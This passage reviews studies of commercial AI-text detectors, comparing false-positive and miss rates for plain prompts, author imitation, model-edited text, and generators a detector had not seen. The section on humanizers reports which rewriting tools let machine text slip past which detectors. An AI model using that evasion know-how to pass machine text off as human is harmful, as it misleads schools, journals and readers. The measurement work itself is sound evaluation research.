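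The products have changed since that report. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes Pangram 3.0 as still using mining and mirrors, and GPTZero as a neural classifier trained on human and machine text. Epoch AI, a research group, instead says GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much perplexity varies within a text. Emi and Spero attribute that approach to GPTZero's original version, so Epoch AI's description may be out of date.

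### Tests with plain prompts

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a RoBERTa classifier on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. These were 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each wrote a matching set. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5.

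| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed, depending on the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

Jabarian and Imas report even lower error rates for Pangram when they chose the threshold separately for each genre, using the test passages. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels. A user could not know these values in advance, so the results at a threshold of 0.5 are a better guide to ordinary use.

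The study also compared the products at fixed limits on the false-positive rate (FPR). With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of the text from any generator, while GPTZero missed all of it. GPTZero gave nearly every passage an extreme score, and about 14 human passages scored as high as the machine ones, so any threshold that excluded those human passages also excluded the machine ones.

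The RoBERTa classifier is a weak comparison because it is OpenAI's old detector, trained on text from GPT-2, according to an appendix. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, so it fails on text from 2025 models, but we can't infer much from this about open detectors trained on recent text. Shen and colleagues found that a plain RoBERTa did about as well as more elaborate detectors once they retrained it on suitable data.

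The classifier's FPR of 95% is suspicious, as is the similar rate that Park and colleagues reported for OpenAI's detector. Swapped class probabilities could explain both. Correcting such a swap would not make the classifier reliable here, because its AUROC would then range from 0.22 to 0.60.

The commercial products may have scored well partly because the test was easy for them. Most of the human passages come from Project Gutenberg novels or public review datasets, and Pangram was trained mainly on books and reviews. Some test passages may even have been in its training data. The only prompt printed in the paper specifies a topic and a length and asks for clear, human-like text. One of the example machine passages is a refusal to write jokes, which is easy to identify as machine-written.

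Unpublished human texts are a better test, because a detector is unlikely to have trained on them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* used real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Pangram classified at most 0.1% of each year's essays from 2020 to 2022 as AI-written, and GPTZero classified at most 0.3% as AI-written with high confidence. The study found no evidence that the FPR differed for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. These results are markedly better than those of the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested in 2023.

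Some commercial detectors are less accurate. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports a test on ten professional articles from 2020 to 2022. Pangram rated all ten as 0% AI, while ZeroGPT's ratings ranged from 5% to 76% and Sidekicker's from 71% to 100%. Ten articles are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but they show that Pangram's results do not apply to commercial detectors in general.

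### When a model imitates an author

Epoch AI published a harder test in July 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long. The test used five passages from each of 99 well-known authors, divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all leading models at the time, then each wrote two passages per author. For the first, the model read the author's five passages and wrote something new in the same style. For the second, it received only a short prompt on the same topic, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. This gave 297 machine passages of each kind.

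| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plainly prompted passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25 of 99 (25%) | 24 of 99 (24%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

The topics were the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from the prompt. When the prompt included a few examples of an author's writing, each detector missed about a quarter of the scientific passages. The detectors missed only 1% to 5% of the imitated fiction.

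Figures for a single model and genre are less certain, because each rests on only 33 passages, one per author. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini, or 48%, but the true rate is plausibly anywhere from about 33% to 65%. It missed 4 of the 33 by Claude. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but many smaller ones in Epoch AI's results could be.

The miss rates also depend on how one counts a "Mixed" verdict, which Pangram and GPTZero give to text they classify as part human and part machine. Epoch AI counted it as a miss because the machine passages contained no human writing. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%, and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. Neither product gave a "Mixed" verdict on any human passage.

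Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 0.6% if the errors are independent. They may not be, because a detector that misjudges one passage by an author is more likely to misjudge the other four. In the extreme case, where an author's five passages are always judged the same way, the test has only 99 independent observations and the true rate could be as high as 3%. Smaller tests have given similar results. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither product flagged any of 200 human texts from RAID, although that dataset is public and the products may have trained on it.

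Originality.ai performed differently in the two studies. In Jabarian and Imas's test, it missed up to 37% of machine text and flagged almost no human passages. In Epoch AI's test, it caught nearly all machine text written from plain prompts but flagged 4% of the human passages, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages. The studies used different texts, but a newer version with a lower threshold for flagging text would also explain the difference. Anand and colleagues likewise found that Originality.ai detected more machine text but also wrongly flagged more human text. A product's name is therefore not enough to identify the detector that a study tested.

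### Mixed and edited text

Many people write a draft and then ask a model to improve it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had a Gemini model either refine each abstract or write a new one from the article. The table covers the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which predate modern language models.

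| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Refined by a model | 64% | 38% |
| Written by a model from the article | 97% | 84% |

Whether it is an error to flag a refined abstract depends on what the rules allow. Karr and colleagues' prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human-like, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. They nonetheless treat these abstracts as a stand-in for permitted editing and conclude that detectors punish honest writers. The detectors correctly flagged text that a model had reworded, but they can't determine who supplied the ideas, and a school's rule may depend on that.

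Pangram flagged 2% of original chemistry abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and 27% of original theology abstracts from the same years. Karr and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. But theology's usual style is an unlikely explanation, because neither product flagged any of the 74 older theology abstracts. More theologians may now use language models, or the style of theology abstracts may have changed.

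"Mixed" verdicts are much less reliable than "AI" verdicts. Counting both as flags in the admissions study raised Pangram's FPR on essays from before ChatGPT from at most 0.1% to between 1.4% and 2.8%. Between 6% and 12% of applicants had at least one flagged essay. A school that wants to catch partial use of AI would accuse many more honest applicants than one that acts only on "AI" verdicts.

Headers, essay questions and leftover markup can also change a detector's result. The researchers removed them from the files before the main analysis, which changed GPTZero's or Pangram's classification of 1,015 essays (about 2.7%), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. The low FPRs therefore apply to cleaned text, and a school that submits whole documents may get more false flags.

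In real use, the products also disagree more than you would expect from their scores on clean tests. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-written and 500 it had classified as human. GPTZero rated 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as at least partly AI. It isn't known which articles were AI-written, so the 108 could be GPTZero's misses, Pangram's false positives or some of each.

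Humanizers are programs that rewrite machine text to evade detection, and a detector's results on one humanizer do not carry over to another. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on passages rewritten by StealthGPT. Pangram missed at most 5% of the passages for any combination of generator and genre, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. Karr and colleagues tested newer versions of both detectors on machine-written abstracts rewritten by a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, and each detector missed at least 96% of them. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewrites kept their scientific meaning, so some may have been useless as abstracts.

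### A generator the detector had not seen

None of these tests shows clearly how a product handles a new generator, because its maker may already have trained it on text from the models in the test. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* comes closer. In September 2026, the researchers gave Pangram 5,000 human abstracts from the journal *PNAS* and 400 abstracts rewritten by each of 23 model versions. The models reduced each abstract to its main points, then expanded those points into a new paragraph.

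Pangram flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts. Its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. These miss rates are low estimates because the study, unlike Epoch AI, counted a verdict of "AI-assisted" as a detection.

Muse-Glimmer, released in August 2026, was the newest of the 23 models. Epoch AI had already tested the same version of Pangram, 3.3.2, in June. Unless Pangram's maker changed the detector without changing its version number, the detector had not trained on text from Muse-Glimmer. But novelty can't fully explain the missed text, because release date and miss rate had no significant correlation across the 23 models.

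Results from the study's own RoBERTa detectors suggest that Muse-Glimmer was an unusually large shift. The researchers trained each detector on *PNAS* abstracts and rewrites of them by one company's earlier models, then tested it on rewrites by that company's next model at an FPR of 1%. For 18 of the 20 new models, the detector caught at least 85% of rewrites. The detection rate was only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their closest predecessors.

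Muse-Glimmer's text is not inherently hard to recognise, since a detector trained on it caught 97.4%. But a single detector trained on rewrites by all 23 models still missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught nearly everything, but together they flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, although each flagged only about 1% on its own. With a stricter common threshold, they wrongly flagged about as many human abstracts as the single detector did, but missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

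### Do fairness and detection of new generators exclude each other?

Smirnov argues that no detector can both recognise new generators and avoid flagging formal writers, because both depend on how predictable a text is. The commercial results are only a partial test of this claim, because the studies covered different detectors and conditions.

| Study | Detectors | Formal human writing | Share flagged | Generators new to the detector? |
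|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smirnov | One ELECTRA detector, trained for the study | Several kinds, from other sources | 69%, when catching 90% of new generators' text | Yes |
| Epoch AI | Three commercial | Scientific writing | 0–1% | Unknown |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram, GPTZero | Abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | Unknown |
| *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* | Pangram, GPTZero | Admissions essays | Up to 0.3% | No known machine text |
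| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | Pangram | *PNAS* abstracts | 0.02% | Probably, for Muse-Glimmer |

The near-zero rates show that a useful detector does not have to flag formal prose. They don't refute Smirnov's claim, which concerns detectors set to catch 90% of text from generators they have never seen. At its normal setting, which is far more cautious, Pangram caught only about a fifth of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A lower threshold would catch more, but nobody has measured how many formal human texts it would flag.

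The RoBERTa detectors trained on *PNAS* abstracts are stronger evidence against a general conflict. Their human training examples were formal, and they flagged about 1% of formal human abstracts while still catching most rewrites by 18 of 20 new models. Smirnov partly allows for this, treating labelled examples of formal human writing as the only way to avoid the conflict and finding a much smaller conflict when the human texts come from the same domain as the training data. But if a few thousand abstracts are enough for one journal, a company with millions of human documents may be able to do the same for many kinds of writing.

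Companies can also get around the conflict by retraining their detectors often, since a generator is new to a detector only until the detector has been trained on its output. Smirnov's result would then matter mainly in the weeks or months after a generator's release, and for writers whose style is missing from the training data.

A direct test would need a generator released after the product's last training run, and unpublished human texts of similar length, some formal and some informal. Researchers would also need the product's raw scores instead of its labels. They could then lower the threshold until the detector caught 90% of the new generator's text, and count the false positives among the formal and informal human texts. If formal writers were still almost never flagged, Smirnov's claim would be wrong for that product. If they were flagged far more often than informal writers, the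 low rates in current tests would be due to a cautious threshold.
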